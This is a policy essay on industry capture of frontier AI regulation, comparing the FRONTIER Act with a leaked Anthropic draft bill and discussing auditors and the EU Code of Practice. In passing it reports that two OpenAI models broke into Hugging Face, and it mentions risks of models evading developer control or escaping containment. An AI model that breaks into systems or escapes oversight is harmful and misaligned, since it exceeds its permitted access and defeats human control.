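Illinois's legislature passed a frontier AI bill, SB 315, in the spring of 2026. It follows California's SB 53 in using published frameworks and reports, and adds the independent audits that California's legislators had dropped from that bill. The theory of corrosive capture predicts that industry would resist such an addition.

Anthropic has claimed that it was instrumental in the Illinois law, and David Sacks has claimed that the company was principally responsible for state regulation. The two claims deserve equal scepticism, because companies like to take credit for popular laws and their opponents like to blame them for unpopular ones. Neither claim is evidence of what would have happened without Anthropic's help. But a company that works for a stricter law is not behaving as corrosive capture predicts, even if its work made little difference.

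A suspicious reader could offer two other explanations. One is that Anthropic already submits its models to outside evaluators, so an audit duty might cost it less than it would cost its rivals, though the rivals large enough to be covered could easily afford an auditor. The other is that state laws strengthen the case for a federal law to replace them. In its June 2026 blueprint, OpenAI proposed what it called "reverse federalism", which, as Khan explained, would write recent and pending state laws into federal law. A company that expects this has a reason to help draft the state version, and it loses little from a strict state rule if Congress soon overrides it.

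### The FRONTIER Act

The main federal bill began as a bargain over preemption. According to the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation, Representative Jay Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat to support a bill overriding state AI laws. He persuaded Lori Trahan, who wrote that the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had motivated her.

Their June 2026 draft, the Great American AI Act, was 269 pages long. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) noted that the draft's wording could override all three state frontier laws. *The Best AI Bill Congress Hasn't Introduced Yet* described it as a "visibility" bill, because it would have shown the government what developers were doing but would not have prevented a release.

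The bill that followed in July, the FRONTIER Act, does give the government power to stop a model. The text published by the US House of Representatives sorts developers into tiers by their revenue and AI spending over the previous three years. A "large" frontier developer has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending. It must publish a safety framework and hire a third party each year to check whether it follows that framework. A "very large" one has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending. A licensed verifier must also judge whether its protections are adequate.

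The act has its own weaknesses. The June draft would have overridden state laws for three years, but the July bill would override them indefinitely. The Commerce Department can raise the computing and revenue thresholds but cannot lower them, so it could not extend the law to cover dangerous models if better methods let developers build them with less computation. The bill also protects licensed verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless a victim proves wilful misconduct.

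### The draft Anthropic circulated

Anthropic's draft reached congressional offices after the FRONTIER Act, so those offices could compare the two. Rijo (2026) examined a 37-page document, marked privileged and confidential and last edited on 29 September 2026, in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*. The document had no sponsor and did not name Anthropic, but a company spokesperson confirmed the draft and said it represented the proposals Anthropic had advocated since June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

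The document was unfinished. Its findings section was empty, it offered three alternative titles, and some penalties and time limits were blank or in brackets. This supports Anthropic's description of it as a text for discussion, and means nobody can compare its fines with those in other bills.

| | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
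| Regular outside evaluation | Every 180 days | At least every six months, for very large developers |
| Who can be an evaluator | Organisations that register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves | Organisations that the department licenses |
| Who can halt a model | A federal court in Washington, at the department's request | The Commerce Secretary |
| Length of the first halt | 45 days | Up to 45 days |
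| Government standards for safety frameworks | None | Minimum standards, reviewed every year |

The draft is stricter than the FRONTIER Act on coverage. Its computing threshold is ten times lower, and it separates larger developers from smaller ones with a revenue test of $500 million. A developer that earns $600 million in each of three years would count as larger under the draft, but its three-year total of $1.8 billion would fall well short of the $5 billion at which the FRONTIER Act requires a licensed verifier.

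陈 (2026), in *一份秘密草案背后，AI巨头的野心藏不住了* (roughly, "Behind a secret draft, an AI giant's ambition shows"), saw this as a barrier to entry, arguing that established companies could adapt most cheaply and that latecomers would need an expensive "ticket". 陈 counted only five companies that would currently qualify: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. The burden on newcomers therefore lies mostly in the future, and self-certified evaluators should keep it fairly small. A better criticism is that the draft's rules on evaluators and court procedure are too light.

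### The trigger

The draft would let the government block a model only if it poses a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk must also come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control.

These figures, which received much of the press coverage, do little to distinguish the draft from its alternatives. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, traced them to California law, and the FRONTIER Act uses the same two. But the FRONTIER Act covers more kinds of danger than the draft, including chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and acts by an unsupervised model that would be murder, extortion or theft if a person committed them.

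The Chinese article observed that no publicly disclosed AI incident would have met the draft's threshold. This suggests officials might never use the power, although past damage is an imperfect guide because the trigger concerns harm that might happen. Mowshowitz thought the threshold had always been a compromise and that recent incidents, including one involving the model-sharing site Hugging Face, had changed the balance of power between the two sides. Cimino agreed that it was "probably time to re-evaluate thresholds".

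Neither number specifies how likely the harm must be. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a million deaths is a grave danger, with 1,000 expected deaths, but people could reasonably disagree about whether it is "imminent". Much therefore depends on who makes that judgment and what evidence they use.

### Who checks the developers

Both proposals let developers choose and pay the organisations that check them. Anthropic's draft forbids payment that depends on the result, and the FRONTIER Act has the same rule for its yearly compliance audits. Both proposals also give an evaluator 72 hours to alert the Commerce Department to an imminent danger.

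They differ in who may become an evaluator. Under the FRONTIER Act, an applicant must show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit its tests and methods for approval. The department can revoke a verifier's licence if models it approved turn out to have inadequate protections, unless the verifier had reported the problem and the developer ignored its advice. This gives the verifier a reason to be strict.

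The draft has no equivalent. Hashim reported that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicted evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Suppose the law accepts either a thorough evaluation that costs $3 million or a superficial one that costs $300,000. A developer that chooses the thorough one pays ten times as much and is more likely to get an unfavorable result. Some developers would still choose it, to protect their reputations or because they wanted to know the answer, but nothing in the law would make the others do so.

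The rule also affects what the government knows. Mowshowitz pointed out that when officials consider whether to halt a model, the evaluator may be their only source of information from inside the laboratory. A lenient evaluator would therefore weaken both the inspections and the government's power to halt a model.

### Stopping a model

Suppose an evaluator concludes on a Monday that a model could soon help someone release a pathogen, and tells the Commerce Department by Thursday.

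Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could issue a provisional order that day, without warning the developer if the danger were too urgent. The order would take effect as soon as the developer received it. The developer could apply for a hearing, and the Secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the application. The provisional order would lapse within 45 days, but the Secretary could replace it with a renewable final order lasting 90 days. A court could review the evidence only after the final order, and could overturn that order only on narrow grounds, such as that it was arbitrary.

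Under Anthropic's draft, the department would have to ask a federal court to act and make its own detailed case in addition to the evaluator's findings. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluator. If the department took a week to write its petition and the court took another week to rule, the model would stay available for those two weeks.

The court would also have to consider the harm that an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, objected that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. Suppose a 45-day halt would cost everyone $1.2 billion, and the model carried a 2 percent chance of a $200 billion disaster. The expected cost of inaction would be $4 billion, more than three times the cost of the halt, but the draft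 explicitly requires the judge to weigh only the $1.2 billion. The criticism is fair but a little overstated, because a judge would weigh these harms only after finding an imminent risk of mass harm, and could hardly ignore that finding.

Anthropic had reasons to want a judge involved. The Defense Department had designated it a supply chain risk earlier in 2026. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* also reports that Anthropic withdrew models from all its users to avoid the risk of breaching a government measure that concerned foreign users. Under the FRONTIER Act, a hostile Secretary could, on a preliminary finding, cause a company with $10 billion in yearly sales from one model to lose about $1.2 billion in 45 days. Hashim read the draft as the work of a company trying to protect itself from a capricious government.

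Cimino defended the court procedure as a reasonable balance. He said Anthropic wanted courts to act quickly in an emergency, as they can over urgent workplace or chemical dangers, but thought such a large power needed a safeguard against abuse. He accepted that the standard must not be so high that the government could never use the power.

Mowshowitz replied that the comparison counted against the draft, because under workplace safety law a judge can issue a temporary order before hearing from the employer. He also thought workplaces were a poor model for irreversible dangers. He preferred a formal power to take a model down first, followed by a quick challenge in court. This would address most of Anthropic's legitimate worry, since a judge could still correct an abuse within days. The FRONTIER Act does not quite provide this, because a court cannot examine the evidence until the final order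 is issued.

Both proposals also limit how the federal government can restrict a model, which drew criticism. Anthropic's draft would bar other federal agencies and officials from suspending a model, Stanciuc reported. The FRONTIER Act makes its own procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Closing the other routes does less harm to the public when the remaining one is fast.

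### Which state laws would survive

Both texts would override state rules, including stricter ones, on frontier developers' public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but would leave child safety laws alone. The FRONTIER Act still lets state attorneys general receive reports and sue developers for breaking the federal rules, although a federal lawsuit over the same violations would put theirs on hold.

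According to Hashim, Anthropic's draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on catastrophic-risk grounds. The FRONTIER Act's list of forbidden subjects does not include suspending models, so under it a state might still be able to enact something like the release ban in New York's original bill. Calvin concluded that Anthropic's draft "likely makes it harder than under existing law" for a court to block a frontier model, although the bill's stated purpose was to create such a power.

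The draft would also be hard to update. Hashim wrote that it would never allow the Commerce Department to set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model. Because the draft would also override state laws, only Congress could make the rules stricter. Nat Purser of AVERI, a non-profit that studies AI auditing, argued that a law which preempts many state safety laws should at least be able to evolve. Anthropic made nearly the same argument in 2025, when it endorsed SB 53 and asked that regulators be able to update the rules.

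Anthropic also supplied a standard for judging its own preemption clause. In June 2026 it said that Congress should not override state law without enacting a federal law at least as strong as the company's framework, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. The draft does not meet that condition:

- The framework asked for at least one "qualified" independent evaluator, as Quartz (2026) reported. The draft lets evaluators certify themselves.
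- The framework proposed penalties linked to global revenue that would rise with repeated violations. The draft left penalty amounts unsettled.
- The framework named four catastrophic risks, including AI that speeds up AI development. The draft's power to block a model covers three and omits that one.

Hashim did find some parts of the draft better than the FRONTIER Act, including its provisions on developers' security, models that escape containment, and automated AI research. These parts address the dangers that Anthropic talks about most, which is some evidence that its safety staff's concerns influenced the text. The provisions would matter less if nobody reliable checked whether developers complied.

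### Anthropic's explanations

Cimino said Anthropic had always wanted preemption to be narrow, and the draft preserved state laws on children and whistleblowers as well as developers' liability under state common law. He conceded that the wording was "not precise enough" and said Anthropic would revise it to make clear that states could keep an important role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a laboratory's ability to shut down a model.

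He also gave a political reason for including preemption, saying that some members of Congress are reluctant to pass any AI law that does not limit regulation at either the state or federal level. The history of the FRONTIER Act supports him, since Obernolte had sought preemption long before Anthropic's draft appeared. But this reason explains only why a bill might need some preemption. Obernolte and Trahan had already struck a bargain that left more power with the states and gave more to the Commerce Department, so Anthropic had no obvious need to offer Congress better terms for developers.

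Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that the draft was too broad on preemption and that he had not read it. If so, the draft is poor evidence of his personal intentions, but it is still good evidence of the company's conduct, because its federal affairs staff circulated the text and a spokesperson defended it as "sensible policies". Under Carpenter and Moss's test, the question is whether an industry acted with intent, and a company acts through the people it employs to lobby. If a chief executive who publishes long essays on AI policy does not read his company's bill, the company's public statements are an unreliable guide to what it asks for in private.

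### Leaving ordinary law

The draft and the FRONTIER Act both assume that frontier AI needs its own legal regime. Zephyr Teachout, a law professor and longtime critic of corporate power, rejected that assumption in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), published three weeks before the leak. She argued that AI companies are seeking a special regulator, preemption of state law and antitrust immunity for the same purpose, to remove AI from the law that governs everyone else.

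Teachout gave three reasons why companies would want this. First, technology firms grew used to special treatment under Section 230, the 1996 provision that protects websites from liability for what their users post. Second, experts in forecasting AI risks often know little about law. Third, immunity could be worth trillions of dollars, and a new regulator is easier to control than an old one.

In her view, existing law already deters dangerous products because people who suffer harm can sue, and investors avoid companies that face large claims. Lawsuits made cars safer and forced drugmakers to disclose risks that regulators had missed. She wanted stronger rights to sue and stronger whistleblower laws, with any new safety statutes supplementing them.

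She also argued that dividing enforcement among many bodies protects against capture. If an industry had a 30 percent chance of capturing each of five independent enforcers, its chance of capturing all five would be only about 0.2 percent. Real enforcers are less independent, because the same companies and trade associations lobby in every state. Even so, a single uncaptured attorney general can bring a case, while a captured federal regulator with exclusive power can block all enforcement.

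Her argument applies well to the clause in Anthropic's draft that stops state courts from suspending a model. It also applies to the FRONTIER Act's protection of verifiers from lawsuits, which safety advocates who prefer that bill have less reason to mention. It applies less well to Anthropic's draft as a whole, which Cimino says keeps state liability law, and to SB 53, which left existing legal remedies in place.

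Liability is also weakest against the largest disasters. A company worth $50 billion that causes $500 billion in damage can pay at most a tenth of it, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to take care. Courts normally award damages after the harm, and an engineered pandemic might leave no clear evidence of which model had helped. These are good reasons for rules that apply before release, as Teachout accepts, but they don't justify taking away the older remedies. A company that wants both could ask for a federal law that adds to those remedies.

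### One company in three settings

Anthropic criticised a strict bill in New York, claimed credit for a stricter law in Illinois, and gave Congress a text weaker than the leading bill. Corrosive capture alone does not explain the Illinois case, and the federal draft is inconsistent with the view that the company always seeks strong regulation.

Anthropic's objections are more consistent if the company mainly dislikes giving officials discretion. In New York it complained about unclear definitions and enforcement without a chance to correct mistakes. Its federal draft would deny the Commerce Department the power to set standards and require a judge's approval to halt a model. Outside audits would be easier for such a company to accept, because a developer can choose its auditor. But Anthropic had publicly asked for regulators who could update the rules, which clearly weakens this explanation.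 It may have held that view sincerely in 2025 and changed its mind after its disputes with the federal government in 2026.

Whether a law is state or federal may also matter. A weak state law leaves 49 other states and Congress free to do better, whereas a federal ceiling could last for decades. A developer therefore has most to gain from mild terms in the law that overrides the others, and can accept stricter terms elsewhere. This could explain what Anthropic did, but so could an ordinary difference between its state and federal lobbying teams.

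The leaked draft is unusual because it lets outsiders compare a company's private request with its public position. Suppose a reader had thought it 30 percent likely that Anthropic regularly asks for less in private than it advocates in public. A company that does this would produce so weak a draft perhaps 80 percent of the time, while a consistent company might do so 30 percent of the time, through careless drafting or an attempt at compromise. The leak should then raise the reader's estimate to about 53 percent (0.24 ÷ (0.24 + 0.21)). The figures are illustrative, but a single leak should shift a fair-minded reader's view by about that much. It should also raise some suspicion about other companies whose private drafts haven't leaked.

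None of the three cases fully meets Carpenter and Moss's test. New York's law became weaker, but nobody has shown how far Anthropic was responsible. Illinois's law became stricter than the text it was modeled on. The federal draft is the best evidence of a developer's own action, but Congress has not adopted it, so policy has not yet shifted. Anthropic's promised revision will allow a second comparison if the company publishes the text. The clauses to check are those that let states set standards for evaluators, let the Commerce Department tighten the rules, and give a court reasons to act quickly.

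## Using industry knowledge while limiting capture

The public saw Anthropic's draft federal bill only because someone leaked it. Outside lawyers then found its weak points by comparing it with the FRONTIER Act. Governments could arrange that kind of scrutiny without a leak. Few of the remedies scholars propose for capture would stop officials from listening to industry. Most either give others enough information to contradict a company or change who chooses and pays the people who check the company.

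### A third party to enforcement

Officials who deal with the same firms often and flexibly can reach sensible solutions with them, but this closeness also makes capture easier. In *Tripartism* (1991), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed keeping the flexibility and adding a public interest group as a third party. The group would have all the regulator's information, a seat at its negotiations with the firm, and the same power to sue or prosecute as the regulator. Their proposal was for enforcing existing laws, though they thought it might extend to writing rules if more groups took part.

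The group can have interests of its own. Ayres and Braithwaite suggested trade unions for workplace safety and the association of car rental firms for car quality laws. For frontier AI, insurers or large business customers might do the job as well as a safety charity.

The book *Responsive Regulation* explains the problem with a game about sulphur pollution, taken from the political scientist John Scholz. The agency can be flexible and overlook technical breaches, or it can insist on every rule. The firm can cut pollution in good faith or evade the law where it can. The table gives the sulphur removed each year and the firm's yearly cost.

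| | Agency is flexible | Agency is strict |
|---|---|---|
| Firm complies in good faith | 100 tons, $2 million | 125 tons, $4 million |
| Firm evades | 50 tons, $1 million | 75 tons, $3 million |

If the firm and the agency deal with each other only once, the firm saves $1 million by evading, whatever the agency does, and the agency removes another 25 tons by being strict, whatever the firm does. So the firm evades, the agency is strict, and they end up with 75 tons removed at $3 million, though both would prefer 100 tons at $2 million. If they deal with each other every year, the agency can secure the better result by staying flexible while the firm complies and turning strict when the firm evades. Evasion then saves the firm $1 million once and costs it an extra $1 million in each later year that it keeps evading.

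Capture undermines this arrangement. Suppose lobbying makes the agency care so much about the firm's costs that it stays flexible even when the firm evades the law. The firm saves $1 million a year, and the public loses half of the pollution control. If winning over the agency takes $600,000 of lobbying a year, the firm gains $400,000. But if a public interest group can also enforce the law, the firm has to win over both, at a cost of $1.2 million, and complying is cheaper.

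Some influence is useful in this model. An agency that considers a complying firm's costs will be less tempted to demand 125 tons from it, which makes cooperation more stable. Ayres and Braithwaite called this "efficient capture", but it would not count as capture under Carpenter and Moss's definition because the public gains.

Tripartism mainly addresses corrosive capture during enforcement, and there is little evidence that it works. Ayres and Braithwaite described their case for it as "purely theoretical". They also discussed contrary evidence from Scholz, who compared workplace safety enforcement in 34 American states and found it less effective where workers were more involved. But he measured involvement by the number of complaints, and weak enforcement may cause complaints. A right to complain also gives workers much less than tripartism would.

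Applied to SB 53, tripartism would let a designated group read developers' confidential risk summaries and go to court over a broken safety framework if the Attorney General did nothing. Because some of the information in those summaries might help thieves or weapon makers, the state would have to vet the group's staff. The EU has taken a smaller step. According to the Chinese news outlet Yicai (2026), anyone can now complain to its AI Office, which enforces the rules on general-purpose models, and whistleblowers have a confidential channel. Complainants cannot read the office's files or prosecute.

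### Expertise inside government

Information capture and cultural capture are most likely where officials cannot judge technical claims for themselves. *Complexity, capacity, and capture*, by the political scientist Nolan McCarty, argues that a regulator of a complex industry may favour it even while pursuing the public interest, because the regulator needs information the industry has. In Moss and Carpenter's summary of his argument, such regulation may still be better for the public than a ban or no regulation. McCarty proposed making government specialists' careers and training less dependent on the industry.

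Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who later helped lead California's working group on frontier AI, found some evidence that agencies with their own expertise are more independent of the industries they regulate. He compared three American agencies responsible for food, medicines and public health with the bureau that regulates gun dealers. The health agencies had built up their own scientific expertise and were more independent. A comparison of four agencies cannot separate the effect of expertise from that of other differences, such as the politics of guns.

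The obvious counterpart for frontier AI is a government institute that tests models itself, such as Britain's AI Security Institute. It can contradict a developer's account of a model if it has access and enough staff. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 people when the AI Office gained the power to demand access (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Wei and colleagues also recommended building expertise in civil society and finding independent funding for AI research, since a government gains little from consulting academics who depend on the companies.

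In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) proposed a new agency that would enforce safety testing and transparency, encourage competition and protect personal data. They argued that the US government relies on laws written for other purposes to regulate AI. In June 2026, for example, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, then lifted the restriction within weeks after informal negotiations.

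Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had suggested a lighter alternative that summer, an industry body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American securities brokers. The chief executives of OpenAI, SpaceX and Microsoft praised the idea, but Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly told President Trump that a national AI regulator was a mistake. Ramzanali and Lenhart replied that FINRA works only because it enforces laws passed by Congress and a government agency approves its decisions. Without both, an industry body would set its own standards and judge its own members.

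A specialist agency has its own risks. In a study of 96 Australian regulators, Braithwaite and Peter Grabosky found that agencies were less inclined to prosecute when they regulated few companies, dealt with a single industry, sent the same inspectors each time and hired many of those inspectors from the industry. The pattern could reflect productive cooperation or capture. An agency that covered only frontier developers would probably meet all four conditions, because there are so few developers and most people with the right skills work for them.

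A wider remit would help limit capture. The legal scholars Michael Livermore and Richard Revesz argued that the White House office that reviews federal regulations is hard to capture because it deals with every industry. The agency that Ramzanali and Lenhart want would deal with more companies and more critics than one confined to frontier models, though Google, Microsoft and Amazon would be powerful in several of its fields. But combining aims can also lead an agency to favour industry. Christopher Carrigan studied the former American regulator of offshore drilling and traced some of its favourable treatment of industry to legislators who had given it potentially incompatible goals.

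Lawmakers can also divide power among several enforcers, as Teachout recommended. McCarty's argument implies that dividing the expertise as well would make each small agency depend more on industry. The Commerce Department and state attorneys general could avoid this by sharing one public testing institute.

### Who supplied which clause

Nobody outside the negotiations knows who asked California's legislators to drop audits from SB 53. A disclosure rule could fill such gaps by requiring lawmakers to publish any proposed wording they receive, with its author and date, before they vote on the clause. This would help limit both corrosive and entry-barrier capture, since both depend on details of wording. It would also provide evidence for the hardest part of Carpenter and Moss's test, determining whether industry caused the change.

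Germany already publishes some lobbying papers in a parliamentary register. One of them, *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, warned in 2025 that the EU's code for general-purpose AI risked "overly prescriptive, unnecessary and possibly dangerous rules". Anyone can compare the paper's arguments with later versions of the code.

The evidence that publicity changes votes is indirect. Alexander Dyck, David Moss and Luigi Zingales found that American lawmakers in the early twentieth century were more likely to depart from their usual voting patterns after a journalist had exposed a related scandal. Moss and Mary Oey studied three cases in which poorly organised groups defeated well-organised ones, and in each the legislation moved forward after alarming press reports. A list of suggested amendments is much less likely to attract attention than a scandal, so disclosing it would help only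 if journalists or rival groups read it. Disclosure would also miss advice that lobbyists give by telephone, and it would do little about cultural capture, which does not depend on written proposals.

### Power to update, and expiry dates

A technical law that is hard to change favours whoever influenced its original definitions. Legislators can let an agency update the law, as New York did, but this also gives industry a second chance to weaken it. The legal scholar Steven Croley argued that the public comment process helps weaker groups keep up with industry, but companies can overwhelm it, as Wagner described. Courts can strike down a rule that lacks evidence, but only after the agency has issued it and someone entitled to sue has done so.

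An expiry date ends a provision unless legislators renew it. Livermore and Revesz made a related case for regular reviews of existing rules, which require a company to win the same argument repeatedly. If each campaign for a favourable clause costs $2 million, a company would spend $2 million to secure a permanent clause, but $6 million over three campaigns to keep one that expires every five years in place for 15 years.

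An expiry date helps whoever benefits if legislators let a provision lapse. If legislators fail to renew half of all expiring provisions, a safety duty has an even chance of disappearing, and so does a clause that overrides state law. Lawmakers worried about corrosive capture should therefore put expiry dates on concessions to industry and keep safety duties in force until they adopt a replacement. The FRONTIER Act instead overrides state laws with no end date. AI laws are too new to show how well expiry dates work.

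### Choosing and paying the auditors

The best evidence for any of these safeguards comes from an experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Since 1996 the state had required many industrial plants to hire a private auditor each year. The rules already looked strict, since auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for false reports.

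The system still failed. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. According to the team's research summary, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine airborne particles), when 59 percent actually did.

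The researchers took 473 plants around two large cities and assigned about half of them at random to a new system, which changed four things:

- The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20 percent of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
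- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half 52,500.

If an auditor falsified five readings, the engineers would have had about a two-thirds chance of retaking at least one of them (1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67).

Under the old system, 29 percent of audit readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit. The new system cut that rate by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the difference came from the incentives rather than from better auditors. Pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread in readings. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them.

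Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. Other evidence, however, suggested that paying for accuracy helped. They also cautioned that the results might not apply to other sectors.

AI evaluators are in much the same position as Gujarat's auditors before the reform. Under the Illinois law, the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's leaked draft, developers hire their own evaluators. California plans to designate and oversee organisations that verify AI risks. Gujarat also certified its auditors, so official approval may not be enough while clients can still switch to a competitor.

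Central payment is the Gujarat reform that would be easiest to copy for frontier AI. If five developers each needed two evaluations a year at $3 million apiece, and a second team repeated 20 percent of them, the 12 evaluations would cost $36 million. A levy of $7.2 million on each developer would cover this, about 0.07 percent of revenue for a company with $10 billion in yearly sales. Basing the levy on revenue would also stop the cost from falling hardest on smaller rivals.

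Randomly assigning evaluators to AI developers is difficult because few organisations can test frontier models and some have ties to particular developers. A regulator could still choose at random from a short list of evaluators without conflicts. A second team can repeat a test of what a model can do, but it cannot measure whether a company's protections are adequate. Paying evaluators for accuracy would therefore work for test results but work badly for overall judgements.

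In his September 2026 essay on slowing AI development, Dario Amodei proposed that developers give outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access similar to an employee's, and committed Anthropic to doing so. He cited the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected that banks accept supervisors because the government requires it. He also predicted that evaluators earning a fifth as much as the staff around them would eventually apply for jobs at the company. He drew a comparison with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed.

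Amodei's proposal would help evaluators get the kind of access METR lacked when it assessed GPT-5. Karpf's objection is about evaluators' independence. Lawmakers could address both by requiring developers to give evaluators access, paying evaluators competitive salaries from a central fund, and making them wait before joining a developer they have assessed. A long waiting period would deter some of the best candidates.

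### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice tried several of these ideas. The AI Act sets duties for companies that provide general-purpose models, and the code explains how to meet those duties, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* (2025) described the code as a voluntary framework that adds no binding obligations. Companies that do not sign it must still obey the act.

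The European Commission appointed thirteen experts in September 2024 to lead the drafting of the EU AI Code of Practice instead of leaving it to companies. The experts led four working groups and published three drafts for comment. Tech Policy Press' *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* called the involvement of more than 1,000 stakeholders a core innovation.

Participants did not all have the same access. Model providers attended separate workshops with the chairs, according to *Coded for Privileged Access*, a report by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl. Participants said they never received the promised minutes of those workshops. Other organisations submitted questions in advance through a website, where participants voted on which ones to raise, and only those with a slot could speak. Civil society got its own workshop only after the third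 draft. The Commission denied that companies had more access, and Google complained that other participants heavily outnumbered developers.

Separate meetings with developers can be justified because only developers can answer some questions about cost and security. Withholding the minutes is harder to defend because it prevents others from challenging what the developers said.

Kroet's *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (2025) reports that in June 2025 the two groups prepared a complaint about the consultants who supported the drafting. It was addressed to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions. Wavestone, a French consultancy on the contract, had won a Microsoft partner award in 2024, and Intellera belonged to Accenture, which sells generative AI services. Insiders told Corporate Europe Observatory that the consultants reviewed or summarised written comments,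 which could affect what the chairs noticed. Christoph Demmke, an expert on conflicts of interest, thought such ties might be politically problematic but did not automatically amount to a conflict.

The text became weaker between the second draft, in December 2024, and the third, in March 2025.

| Subject | Second draft | Third draft |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | A systemic risk that providers must assess | A risk for "potential consideration" |
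| Copyright in other companies' datasets | Due diligence | Reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information |
| Output that infringes copyright | Prohibition on infringing uses | Reasonable efforts to reduce the risk |

The change on discrimination comes close to meeting Carpenter and Moss's test. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights, which indicates what legislators wanted, and Google and Microsoft had both asked for the downgrade in identical words. But the drafters had a reason that did not depend on lobbying. According to CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), they thought that other parts of the act and other EU laws could deal with these risks better. CDT, a digital rights group, disagreed because those laws did not cover dangers from the models themselves. The European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2025),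 pointed out that the Commission was also trying to cut red tape. Companies may therefore have been pushing for something officials already favoured.

Companies also had bargaining power because they could refuse to sign the code. A civil society participant told Corporate Europe Observatory that without their signatures it would be "a joke". Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused altogether, even though it was one of the companies that had lobbied hardest for the concessions.

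Correcting a flaw in the finished code has proved difficult. A member of the European Parliament pointed out that the act requires providers to keep information about energy consumption, but the code seems to exempt them in some circumstances. The Commission answered that it could only judge the code as a whole. According to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation* (2026), the Ombudswoman opened an inquiry and asked the Commission to explain that position. If the Commission is right, officials cannot correct an individual clause that industry has weakened.

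Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to the European market and fine companies up to 3 percent of global revenue or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, 3 percent is $300 million, while the maximum under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. But these powers don't ensure that regulators know what to investigate. In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the act, complained that the EU learned of it from a company blog post.

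### What safeguards cost

Consultation takes time. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI was due by 2 May 2025 and appeared on 10 July, about ten weeks late. Suppose that a law shaped mainly by industry would bring the public $60 million a year, and that consultation raises the figure to $70 million. A ten-week delay would then cost the public about $11.5 million, which the better law would make up in about 14 months. Consultation is less worthwhile if the law needs replacing every year or two, as rules on AI may. Delay also benefits any company that would prefer no law, so a consultation needs a firm end date.

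Taking part is also expensive. Many civil society groups had only one or two people to follow the whole drafting of the code, and often had little time to comment. Ayres and Braithwaite warned that weaker parties need more than legal rights, and thought the state should pay for their technical advisers.

Other safeguards reduce what officials learn. A developer that expects its emails to become public may write fewer and send lawyers to meetings instead of engineers. Rotating inspectors makes corruption harder but also prevents the long working relationships in which firms volunteer information. A ban on hiring from industry would shut out many of the people who understand frontier models. Governments can limit the loss by publishing proposed legal wording and who wrote it, while keeping security details and test results confidential.

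Groups given power to check industry can misuse it. Ayres and Braithwaite worried about the "zealous" group that prefers a public fight to a workable settlement, partly because conflict attracts members and donations. They thought groups with real influence would behave more responsibly. *Self-interest and responsive regulation*, a critique of their work, argued that they had not taken the subtle influence of interest groups seriously enough. A group with the power to sue over AI models could block useful ones, and a developer could quietly fund a friendly group to fill that watchdog role.

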